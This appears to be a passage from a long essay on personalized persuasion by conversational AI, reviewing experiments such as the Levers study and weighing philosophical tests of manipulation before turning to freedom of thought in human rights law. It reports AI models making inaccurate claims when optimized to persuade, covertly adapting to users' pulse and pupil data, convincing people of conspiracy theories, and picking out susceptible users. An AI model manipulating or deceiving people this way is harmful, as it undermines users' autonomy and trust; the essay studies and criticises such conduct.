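*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which appeared in *Science* in December 2025, draws on 76,977 responses from adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 and wrote down their reasons. Most then talked for an average of nine minutes with an AI that argued for one side, and everyone rated the statement again. The researchers used 19 language models and 707 political issues. They randomly varied how the AI argued and whether it had information about the participant beforehand.

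The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to add the participant's starting rating and written reasons to the model's instructions. Another was to train models further on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the participant's rating, reasons and nine other facts: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and how much the issue mattered to the person.

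The most elaborate method used a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a reply will change the participant's opinion. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations with measured changes of opinion. At each turn the AI drafted 12 or 20 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the largest predicted effect. A company searching for the headline most likely to work on Ruth would do much the same thing. In the personalized version, the reward model also received the participant's rating, reasons and nine facts.

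Across the three methods, personalization added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any of the experiments. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personalization accounted for roughly a twentieth of the effect. Other changes to the AI had larger effects.

| Change to the AI | Points added |
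|---|---|
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Ten times as much computation in initial training | 1.6 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Reward model, with openly available models | 2.3 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |

The last row compares two models that the researchers believe are the same size. They differ in their post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text. Post-training can also make up for a model's small size. The reward model raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o.

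Several of these changes also made the AI less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. Overall, the newer version's claims were accurate 12.5 percentage points less often than the older version's. In the conversations that the researchers' analysis identified as likely to be most persuasive, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points, and 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

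The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. Telling one model to invent facts made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues later gave the AI that beat the elite debaters the instruction to argue using information. A campaign that wanted to shift Ruth's views further would probably gain more from this instruction than from knowing nine facts about her.

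### Advertisements for extraverts

Other researchers have found better results for personalization, at least when they ask people what they think of a message. In the first experiment in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements, such as one for an enthusiastic extravert and one for someone reserved and quiet. The 120 participants compared the ads in each pair and took a personality test. The more extraverted they were, the more they favored the extravert's ad. The same was true of openness and conscientiousness, but not agreeableness.

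The pattern held when the researchers repeated the experiment with 471 people. Telling some of them that an AI had written the ads to suit particular personalities made no detectable difference. If that is generally true, labeling a message as written for Ruth would not protect her much.

Matz and colleagues also asked what people would pay. In one experiment, a person one standard deviation more extraverted than average would pay about $33 more for the phone in the ad aimed at extraverts. In the strictest test, each of 320 people saw only one iPhone ad and one speech about climate change. They rated messages that matched their personality or politics as more effective, but were not willing to pay or donate significantly more.

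Most of these experiments compared a message matched to the reader with one written for a different kind of person. An introvert may have preferred the quiet ad only because the loud one was off-putting, in which case a plain ad might have done just as well. People can also like a message without changing their minds. The same caution applies to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), in which people rated real British political ads as more persuasive when the ads suited their level of openness.

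### What the 81 percent compares

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger figure. In this experiment, 900 Americans debated subjects such as school uniforms for ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents were also given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 percent higher than when they debated a person who did not have it.

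The 81.2 percent rise is in the odds, not in the number of people persuaded. If 40 percent of participants would otherwise have ended up on their opponent's side, a rise of that size would bring the share to 55 percent.

The figure also combines the effect of switching to an AI with the effect of personalization, because it compares GPT-4 using the six facts with human opponents who had no personal information. Without the facts, GPT-4 had odds 21.9 percent higher than the human opponents, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4's odds were 48.7 percent higher with the facts than without them, with a confidence interval running from a 2.9 percent fall to a 127.6 percent rise.

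The original article called that last difference statistically significant. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew the claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. With only 150 debates per type of opponent, the experiment was too small to show whether a profile was useless or very useful. Human opponents who received the six facts did no better than those who did not, but they had only a few minutes to use the information.

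The length limit in this study may have favored personalization. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not present as many facts as the models in the Levers study did. Information about which argument to choose may help an AI more when its message is that short, as the sentence about the drop-off bays was.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between language models and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations). This result provides little evidence about personalization, because only one of the 12 comparisons involved it, and that one came from Salvi and colleagues' debates.

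### When the profile is wrong

A company that personalizes its messages will sometimes misjudge the recipient, and two experiments on charity appeals measured the effect of such errors. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, gave each participant a 10-cent bonus and six short social media posts, each asking for money for a different cancer charity. Participants could keep the bonus or divide it among the charities. Human writers and GPT-4.5 had written some posts for a general audience and others for groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw some posts written for people like them and some written for people with the opposite traits. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might get an appeal meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman.

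In the first experiment, with 658 people, correctly personalized posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, they raised significantly more. The average correctly personalized post received 13.7 percent of the bonus, compared with 11.1 percent for a generic post and 11.0 percent for a wrongly personalized one.

The ratings were less favorable to personalization. In the second experiment, people rated GPT-4.5's generic posts 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its correctly personalized posts 4.93 and its wrongly personalized posts 4.55. The first experiment also found that wrong personalization lowered ratings, while correct personalization did not raise them. Ratings of human-written posts did not measurably drop when the posts reached the wrong reader, perhaps because their writers tailored them less heavily.

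Responses on the "Like" and "Dislike" buttons give a rough idea of how accurately a company would need to personalize. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4.5's generic posts scored 0.65 in the second experiment, correctly personalized ones 0.68 and wrongly personalized ones 0.46. Taken at face value, these figures mean a company would have to guess right about 86 percent of the time before personalized posts did better than generic ones. Real mistakes would usually be milder, since the wrongly personalized posts got nearly everything about the reader wrong. But digital twins are often wrong about individuals, and a twin that misjudged Ruth could make the campaign's message worse.

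### Hidden pulse and pupil data

Ruth's watch could give the assistant a different kind of information, one that changes while she reads. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil width. Each held four conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they had expressed. In two of these, the model received the measurements after each of the person's replies. The researchers told participants about this halfway through the session, so the sensing was hidden in one of those two conversations and disclosed in the other.

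Participants rated their opinions on a seven-point scale before and after each conversation. They moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements (53 percent) and 12 of 46 without them (26 percent). These counts exclude three conversations that began at the neutral midpoint. The average difference was 0.57 points, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 1.07.

With so few people, the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. The comparison also changed two things at once. When the model received the measurements, it also received an instruction to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt without mentioning the signals. In the other conversations it had neither.

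In a small test before the main experiment, Wei and colleagues separated the effect of the data from the effect of the instruction to use them. Judges checked whether replies had adapted to the person's emotion, and saw signs of this in 99.6 percent of judgments when the chatbot had both the data and the instruction, 15.1 percent when it had only the instruction, and 2.8 percent when it had only the data. This suggests that the data changed what the chatbot wrote, provided it had been told to use them. But the test did not measure persuasion, and the main experiment had no group in which the chatbot had only the instruction.

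The instruction could have made the chatbot more persuasive by making it more assertive. About 68 percent of its replies contained a question mark when it had the measurements, compared with 92 percent when it did not. Researchers could test whether Ruth's pulse matters by giving the chatbot the same instruction each time but secretly substituting another person's pulse in half the conversations. If those conversations were as persuasive as the rest, her own pulse would have added nothing.

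Knowing about the sensing may not help people protect themselves. After participants learned about it, they rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but there was no sign that their opinions moved less. The design cannot separate the effect of the disclosure from that of being in the second half of the session. Still, one participant who knew about the sensing said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

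### Five days of advice

In most of these experiments, people talked to the AI only once. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations. Another's received a profile based on a questionnaire that typically took 26 minutes to complete. A control group's chatbot started afresh every day.

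People in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to rate it as more competent and useful. Participants noticed the personalization, but it had no detectable effect on these changes. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the changes to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group that didn't use the chatbot, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions every day.

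After the first session, people in both personalized groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than people in the control group. The chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day and differed from the control chatbot only in its instructions on how to personalize. Those instructions must therefore explain the gap in that group, rather than any knowledge of the person. The group with questionnaire profiles gradually caught up with the control group.

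The chatbot was giving advice, not trying to change political opinions, so the experiment cannot show how well it would have done so. But it suggests how a company could build trust and collect personal information before trying to persuade someone. Over the five days, the amount of personal information people revealed grew faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Ruth's assistant may gain her trust just by being available every day, and its memory may encourage her to add to the log.

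### Two readings of the small effects

Personal information may add so little because knowing the person matters little, or because the profiles contained little information and the models used it badly. An invented example shows how hard it is to tell these two explanations apart.

Suppose a fifth of the voters in Ruth's town look after a sick relative. The campaign has one message about the clinic and one about clean air, and each moves carers by a different number of points than it moves other voters.

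| Message | Carers | Other voters | Town average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic message for everyone | 12 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Clean-air message for everyone | 4 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Better message for each person | 12 | 8 | 8.8 |

Perfect knowledge of who is a carer would add 1.6 points, the difference between 8.8 and 7.2. The general rule is:

*most that knowledge can add = average effect of each person's best message − average effect of the best single message*

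If the clean-air message were best for everyone, this would be zero, however much data the campaign had.

Suppose the company's model finds only half the carers and mistakes a tenth of the other voters for carers. The carers it finds add 0.8 points to the town average, but the mistakes subtract 0.48, so the net gain is 0.32. A researcher who saw only the 0.32 could not tell whether there was little to gain or the company's model was poor.

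Some evidence suggests that knowing the individual adds little to persuasion. Salvi and colleagues note that targeting works only if people respond differently to the same message, and that earlier research has cast doubt on whether they do. They cite an analysis of 59 experiments in which political advertisements had small effects regardless of who saw them. The profiles in the Levers study also included people's own reasons for their opinions, which are more useful than demographics. The study tested two strategies that require the AI to adapt to its listener, drawing out the person's views before arguing and appealing to the person's moral values. Both did worse than simply telling the AI to be persuasive.

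There is also evidence that models use profiles badly. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a fuller personality profile, it addressed the traits one by one instead of combining them, so the researchers switched to describing only each person's most unusual trait. In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) studied a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their minds. They asked language models to predict which replies would succeed, sometimes with a profile drawn from the original poster's earlier posts.

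Generic profiles often made the predictions worse. The researchers then trained one program to search a person's history for relevant posts and another to summarize them for the argument at hand. With these profiles, Llama 3.3's F1 score rose from 0.33 to 0.47. This is a step toward predicting how a particular message will affect a particular person, which the campaign needs to do.

The improvement is smaller on another measure, which is how often a model would correctly pick a reply that changed someone's mind over one that did not. Llama 3.3 would be right about 65 percent of the time without a profile and 68 percent with one. For GPT-4o mini, the figure fell from 64 to 63 percent. The trained profiles did not improve the smallest of the three models' results on political posts. Better use of the data seems to help, but only a little so far.

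Conversation complicates both readings, because someone arguing with an AI soon says what they think and why. An AI without a profile therefore quickly learns some of what a profile would contain, so the Levers study measured what advance information adds to what people reveal anyway. Ruth's log could add more when the assistant slips a single sentence into an answer about parking, because the assistant has no such chance to learn.

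The experiments also tested personal data only as a way to choose what to say. A campaign can also use it to choose whom to talk to. In the Levers study, the average effect was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the AI's position, compared with 9.4 among all participants. A campaign that knew who disagreed could therefore choose conversations that move opinions 5.8 points further on average, over 13 times the gain from personalizing what the AI says. Those people had more room to move on the scale, and many may still have disagreed afterward, so the advantage in votes could be much smaller. But finding them requires only a rough guess about each person, which a campaign can often make from a behavior log.

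### An experiment to decide between them

A better test would recruit regular users of an assistant who agree to donate a year of chats and to let an AI try to change their minds about a local issue. The AI would argue for a randomly chosen side with each person, so the experiment would not push the town one way.

In the first stage, each person would read one of ten short messages, chosen at random, and rate their opinion before and after. A program would learn from these results which messages persuade people with which kinds of logs.

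The second stage would use new participants, divided at random into five groups. The same program would choose a message for each person, using different information in each group:

| Group | Information used to choose the message |
|---|---|
| Best single message | None |
| Short profile | Starting opinion and nine facts |
| Own log | A year of the person's chats |
| Stranger's log | A year of chats from someone with the same nine facts |
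| Interview | A long talk about the issue and what might change the person's mind |

To prepare the program for the last group, the researchers would also have to interview some of the first-stage participants before those participants read their message. Everyone in the second stage would rate their opinion immediately and again six weeks later, and say whether they had noticed any tailoring. A second version of the experiment would use conversations, with the same instructions and reply-length limit in every group.

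If using people's own logs persuades them several points more than using either the short profile or the best single message, the profiles in earlier experiments were too thin. Comparing the results with those from strangers' logs, which are just as long and detailed, would show whether the gain came from information about the right person. If interviews worked and logs did not, the interviews would have captured useful facts that Ruth had not typed into her assistant. If even the interviews added nothing, either people respond to these messages in much the same way or the program cannot predict the differences. Testing a stronger program on the same data would help distinguish these two explanations.

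The experiment would be difficult to run because it needs so many people. If people's opinions after the message have a standard deviation of 18 points, after adjusting for their initial opinions, researchers would need about 5,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point difference between two groups. The second stage alone would need 25,000 people. By comparison, Zaman and Garimella collected 1,057 chat histories. A company with millions of users already has enough logs to run most of this experiment, and it could measure clicks or purchases instead of asking people for their opinions.

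## The line between persuasion and manipulation

Suppose the company ran that experiment and found that a year of chats made its messages three points more persuasive. It still might not wrong Ruth by using them. Her friends also know what moves her, and few people would object if one of them brought up her mother's clinic in an argument about parking. Anyone who claims that some steering is wrong in a way that ordinary persuasion is not needs to explain the difference.

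Philosophers often place manipulation between rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons to weigh, and coercion, which leaves her no acceptable alternative. But a lot of influence falls between those two, and not all of it is manipulation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives the example of dressing up for a job interview, which is neither an argument nor a threat.

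### Four tests

One old idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, so that an influence is manipulative if it works without passing through the person's own deliberation. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes two problems with this test. Taken strictly, it excuses guilt trips and nagging, because their targets do deliberate. If it is loosened so that any influence other than argument fails, it condemns graphic warnings about smoking. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes a middle position, calling an influence manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) object in *Online Manipulation* that deciding how much is sufficient requires a value judgment.

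Susser and colleagues propose another test, which is *whether the influence is hidden*, so that the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware. They consider hiddenness the only strictly necessary condition for manipulation. Manipulators usually impose a hidden influence by exploiting weaknesses such as biases or guilt, and targeting a particular person's weaknesses makes it more worrying. Suppose you love martinis but have agreed that you shouldn't drink tonight. Some friends wave martinis under your nose. Others secretly arrange for you to come across articles about the calories in alcohol, and you stay sober. Susser and colleagues hold that only the second group manipulated you, even though you approve of the result, because you could take the first group's efforts into account when deciding but didn't know about the second group's.

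An influence can count as open even if people don't know everything about it, as long as their ordinary assumptions about it are right. Smokers can guess why there are health warnings on cigarette packs. But the same warnings would be manipulative if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for them in order to turn smokers into drinkers. Similarly, Ruth assumes the assistant mentions the drop-off bays because she asked about parking.

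*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation by the influencer's intention. An influencer manipulates someone by trying to move her beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the influencer thinks they should be. For Noggle, beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. Describing starving children vividly therefore isn't manipulative if the speaker thinks their suffering deserves that much weight. Noggle models this account on lying, since someone who sincerely says that the earth is flat isn't lying. Similarly, a sincere racist who stirs up fear isn't manipulating anyone, though Noggle adds that he may be doing something worse.

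*(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) describes manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator uses some method to get a person to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons she has for it. The test is whether the influencer would have used the method even if it showed the person no reasons. The influencer doesn't have to hide anything and may mean well. Klenk suspects that careless influence is often permissible, for instance when parents deal with small children.

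### Four attempts on Ruth

Each of the following aims to win Ruth over to closing the street.

- Her oldest friend, who openly supports the plan, picks the true argument most likely to move her, which is the one about the drop-off bays.
- The assistant does the same for millions of users in many towns. It says which side it is arguing for, but not how it chose each person's argument.
- The assistant saves the argument for a night when Ruth's watch and messages suggest that she is exhausted, because tired users agree more readily.
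- The assistant tells her, truthfully, that the plan puts drop-off bays at the clinic door. It leaves out that they will be closed on weekday mornings, when her mother has her appointments.

| | Bypasses reason? | Hidden? | Meant to lead astray? | Careless about reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | No | No | No | Only if any argument that worked would have done |
| Assistant, millions of users | No | Depends on what users must know | Not if its makers believe the arguments | Yes, if it aims only at agreement |
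| Waits until she is tired | Not entirely | Yes | Yes, if it counts on her judging badly | Yes |
| True facts, chosen to mislead | No | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |

The friend is persuading rather than manipulating, unless she would have been just as willing to use a bad argument. In that case she is careless in Klenk's sense, even though the argument she used was true and relevant.

Whether the assistant that talks to millions is manipulative under the hidden-influence test depends on what has to be hidden. Klenk asks whether it is the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way the influence was generated. If it is only the outcome, the company isn't manipulating users, because the assistant announces the outcome. If users must also know how the software arrived at a message, a great many helpful answers count as manipulation too.

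Noggle's test has a different problem here because it depends on what the influencer believes. The software may not believe anything, and nobody at the company has read the messages. Williams and colleagues' model learned to pick out susceptible users without being told to. *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* (Cheong, 2024) does not require intent and defines AI manipulation as subtle, covert influence on users' thoughts, decisions or beliefs without their full awareness. This definition covers Williams and colleagues' model, but it also seems to cover an assistant that slightly favors some view because its training text did. Klenk's test is easier to apply, since a program designed only to get users to agree is indifferent to reasons.

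None of this explains why we should judge the machine more harshly than the friend when they say the same words. Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* argues that AI-generated content should be held to stricter standards than people ordinarily face. Scale is one reason to agree. A friend who misjudges what is good for Ruth affects one vote, but an assistant that makes the same mistake could affect elections in every town it serves.

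When the assistant waits until Ruth is tired, she still thinks about the argument, but less well. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Uber sent drivers messages urging them to keep driving. The drivers could see through these messages, but manipulation would have been a worry if Uber had secretly timed them to when drivers' bills came due. If the assistant admits that it waited for Ruth to be tired, its influence no longer counts as manipulation under the hidden-influence test, though she is just as tired. Susser and colleagues would reply that either she can resist, and has been moved by bad reasons, or she can't, and this is coercion. Neither description seems right, because nobody has threatened her and the assistant is still taking advantage of her exhaustion.

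Under Noggle's test, a company that expects Ruth's judgment to be worse when she is tired is manipulating her, but a campaigner who sincerely thinks tiredness will make her less stubborn and more sensible is not. That is hard to accept, because both do the same thing to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a better explanation of the wrong from Michael Cholbi, who suggests that people whose resistance has worn down may form intentions that don't reflect their considered values.

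The misleading facts cause the most trouble for the idea that manipulation bypasses reason, because Ruth may reason faultlessly from what the assistant tells her and still get the wrong answer. Susser and colleagues can count this as manipulation because the selection is hidden. Noggle can too, since he counts a charity's silence about its overheads as manipulation. Klenk's definition has more trouble because it mentions only reasons *for* what the influencer wants. A company that took care to show Ruth genuine reasons to support the plan, while hiding every reason to oppose it, would not be careless in that sense. Requiring concern for reasons on both sides would fix this, but it would also count most campaign leaflets as manipulation.

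Some philosophers conclude that no single test separates persuasion from manipulation. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, treats manipulation as a matter of degree, with features such as exploiting vulnerabilities or lacking transparency, none of which is essential. Sunstein thinks a legal right against manipulation needs only an approximate definition that identifies the forms governments should regulate. Legislators have already written definitions, although philosophers still disagree.

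### Does knowing her make it worse?

Susser and colleagues worry about targeting because influence fitted to someone's particular weaknesses should work better. If that were the only objection, the evidence so far would give little reason to worry about Ruth's log, since personal information added less than half a point on average in the Levers study.

Her friend probably knows more about her than the log records, including things she would never type. This knowledge makes the friend a better adviser, so knowing a lot about her can't be what is wrong with the assistant. We can find the problem by removing the other differences between the friend and the assistant.

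Much of the complaint is about secrecy. That part would go away if the assistant added that the campaign paid for the clinic sentence and that it chose the sentence because of what she wrote about her mother, even if the sentence worked just as well. In the bookshop experiment, a warning and a label left most of the chatbot's effect in place. Anyone who finds that disturbing must think something besides the secrecy is wrong.

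Klenk gives a possible example of manipulation that hides nothing from its target. Zaire, an expert in online marketing, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had no plans for children and knows exactly why she is getting the advertisements, yet she begins to have doubts. The advertisers want a sale and don't care whether a child would be good for her.

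Suppose the aim also changes, and Ruth asks her assistant to use everything it knows about her to find the strongest honest case against her own view. The assistant has the same knowledge as before, but it's hard to see what she could object to.

The remaining factor is unequal power. Shaheed's UN report treats both unequal power and concealment as relevant. Ruth can argue with her friend, ask other people about her, and stop seeing her, but she can't study the company the way it studies her, and nobody else hears what it tells each of its other users.

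How the company got its detailed knowledge can also matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Patricia Greenspan's suggestion that manipulation, when it is immoral, violates the terms of a relationship. Ruth told the assistant about the clinic to get help with her mother's operation. Selling access to that worry breaks those terms, whether or not the sentence persuades her. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. On that view, the company might wrong Ruth by betraying a confidence, but the manipulation would not be a further wrong.

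### Fitting evidence to the believer

Tailoring an argument to a person may even respect her reason more than giving her a generic one, because a tailored argument can address her own reasons for a belief. A rebuttal of someone else's reasons gives her little to reconsider.

In an experiment published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation, responding to that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the drop had not faded two months later. *Just the Facts* (2026) puts the effects in the original studies at 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, which is unusually large for beliefs this hard to correct.

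The follow-up also varied the AI's instructions to find out why the conversations worked. The effect shrank substantially only when the AI was told to persuade without factual evidence and arguments. In both the AI's replies and the participants' own accounts, factual argument was associated with larger drops in belief, while rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy were not. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to theories about events that are still developing.

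So an AI can tailor its argument to a person and still change her mind with evidence. The original experiment does not show how much the tailoring helped, because the control group talked with the AI about an unrelated subject instead of hearing the same evidence without tailoring. It also concerned theories that the evidence often clearly contradicts. Facts alone may not settle whether to close Ruth's street, since cyclists and shopkeepers can agree on all the facts and still want different things.

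The result is also a problem for Klenk's test. A company could learn from this research that facts work best and use them only because they work. By that test, the company would be manipulating people even though it gave them only good reasons.

The main reply to Costello and colleagues is that the same method works for falsehoods. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four studies in which participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. Choosing undecided people allowed a fair comparison, since committed believers and skeptics differ in many other ways. The AI could also talk people into these theories. Afterwards the researchers told participants when the AI had deceived them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims.

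An honest conversation of this kind and a dishonest one may look much the same to the person taking part. In both, an attentive partner answers her doubts with what looks like evidence. The idea that manipulation bypasses reason does not distinguish the two. Massimo Renzo, another philosopher the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, offers a better explanation when he argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to reason in order to stop them from responding properly to the reasons they have. The dishonest AI depends on the person thinking about the false things it tells her.

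### Thirty-seven claims in fourteen minutes

In 2019, Susser and colleagues expected surveillance to expose people's weaknesses and digital platforms to exploit them. The experiments on AI persuasion support this view less than one might think. Manipulative tactics did not reliably make the AI more persuasive, and it seems to have outperformed elite debaters by making more claims, although the evidence on that is mixed.

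If making many claims is the main way AI persuades, a company could persuade Ruth without knowing any of her weaknesses or hiding anything. Its assistant could announce that the campaign is paying it, then make 37 factual claims in a 14-minute conversation. At two minutes per claim, Ruth would need 74 minutes to check them all. If 30 percent were inaccurate, as in the most persuasive conversations in the Levers study, she would have about 11 inaccurate claims to find.

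This assistant might pass the hidden-influence test as long as its makers believed what it said, because Ruth knows who is trying to persuade her and of what. Her limited time to check is a weakness of a sort, but everyone has it, and it can be discovered without a behavior log. Noggle describes a more similar case, in which a manipulator floods someone's attention with irrelevant information so that she can't concentrate on what matters. But the 37 claims might all be relevant. Under Klenk's test, the assistant manipulates Ruth if the company chose to make so many claims only because doing so works. But a conscientious campaigner could make just as many, and Ruth would have the same trouble checking them.

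A dense argument isn't always manipulative, since even a good textbook contains more claims than most readers will check. The problems with this assistant are that many of its claims are false and that the shopkeepers can't answer as fast as it makes them. Checking its accuracy and giving the shopkeepers a comparable chance to reply would help more than a ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, which would do little about either problem.

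### The clinic sentence

The sentence the campaign bought in Ruth's original case is true and relevant to her question. It probably isn't manipulation by Noggle's test, unless the company thinks it will make her give the bays too much weight. It is manipulation by Susser and colleagues' test, because she reasonably assumes that nobody paid for the answer. Klenk would ask whether the company cared about anything except the effect. The strongest complaint is that the company sold its influence over her without telling her, and used her worries about her mother to do it.

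Even clear manipulation is not always wrong on balance. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Most philosophers would accept this because the good that manipulation does can outweigh what is wrong with it. But freedom of thought is an absolute right, which allows no such weighing. If all manipulation violated it, the interrogator could not manipulate the terrorist even to stop the bomb, so the right must protect people against something narrower than manipulation in general.

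## Freedom of thought in international human rights law

No treaty defines freedom of thought. The provisions that protect it are only a few lines long, so lawyers have had to work out most of their meaning from drafting records, official commentary and a handful of cases.

### The treaty texts

Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone "the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion". The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966, repeats the phrase in its own Article 18. Unlike the Declaration, the Covenant is a treaty and binds the states that join it.

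The Covenant treats holding a belief differently from acting on it. Article 18 allows states to restrict the freedom to manifest a religion or belief, for instance through worship or teaching, if the restriction is set out in law and necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or other people's rights. This clause covers only manifestation, so a state cannot use it to justify interfering with what people think. The first paragraph of Article 19 likewise gives everyone the right to hold opinions without interference, and the article permits restrictions only on expression. A state may suspend many other rights in a public emergency, but it may not suspend Article 18.

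In 1993 the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, published its interpretation of Article 18 as General Comment 22. According to the Committee, the article protects thought on all matters, not only religious ones, it permits no limits on freedom of thought, and nobody may be forced to reveal their thoughts. One reason to protect thoughts more broadly than their expression, according to the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz, is that a thought that stays in someone's head generally cannot hurt anybody else.

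Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights has much the same structure. The Convention does not include Article 9 among the rights that states may not suspend in an emergency, but European states that have joined the Covenant remain bound by its stricter rule. The American Convention on Human Rights protects thought and expression in a single article, and Shaheed observes that freedom of thought does not appear to be absolute under that convention.

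### What the drafters wanted

Early drafts of the Universal Declaration's article protected only religion and conscience. Ligthart (2025) recounts in *What is thought, or what should it be?* that delegates added "thought" so that the article would also cover philosophical, political and scientific views. Lindkvist (2014) describes the emphasis on inner freedom in *Shrines and Souls* as a break with earlier conceptions of religious liberty, which had centered on practicing a religion.

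The delegates praised the right in grand terms. Charles Malik of Lebanon spoke of a person's "most sacred and inviolable possessions", and René Cassin of France called freedom of thought the origin of all other rights. They said much less about what it forbids. Bublitz (2025), in *‘The Mind and Conscience Are the Person’s Most Sacred Possessions’*, traces the article through its drafts and finds only a few relevant remarks, mostly in records from 1947 to 1949. Elsewhere he explains that the negotiators worked under heavy political and time pressure and left the details to later interpretation.

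The later records do bear on Ruth in one respect, because they show that the delegates who drafted the Covenant's ban on coercion in matters of belief thought it should not apply to moral or intellectual persuasion.

### Why there are so few cases

More than 100 national constitutions recognize freedom of thought, yet courts hardly ever apply it. One reason may be that people long assumed nobody could take it away. The legal scholar Timo Istace describes an old view of the mind as an impregnable fortress that needed little legal protection.

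Judges also tend to decide cases about freedom of thought on other grounds. The Human Rights Committee has twice declined to consider freedom of thought because it had already found a violation of freedom of expression. In *Riera Blume v. Spain*, a case about suspected sect members confined in a hotel for "deprogramming", the European Court of Human Rights relied on the right to liberty and did not examine the case separately under Article 9.

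Shaheed identifies one possible exception in the Committee's record. South Korea offered prisoners such as Yong-Joo Kang better treatment and a better chance of parole if they renounced their political beliefs. In 2003 the Committee found this system coercive and in violation of Articles 18 and 19, read together with the ban on discrimination. But it also noted that the government had failed to show the system was necessary, a question that should not arise if the right is absolute.

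A few rulings come closer to Ruth's situation. The European Court has described an intention to vote for a particular party as essentially a thought within the *forum internum*, and Ruth's leaning toward no is a similar kind of thought. Spain's Constitutional Court has ruled that political microtargeting, which uses personal data to tailor what voters see, threatened the constitutional principle of "ideological freedom". Scholars interpret that principle as a mixture of freedom of thought and freedom of opinion.

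### Four protections

Shiner and O'Callaghan (2025), in *The Cambridge Handbook of the Right to Freedom of Thought*, write that there is still no authority on precisely what the right means. Discussions usually start from the four attributes that Shaheed proposed in 2021, in what ODIHR calls the first substantive commentary on the right within the UN system.

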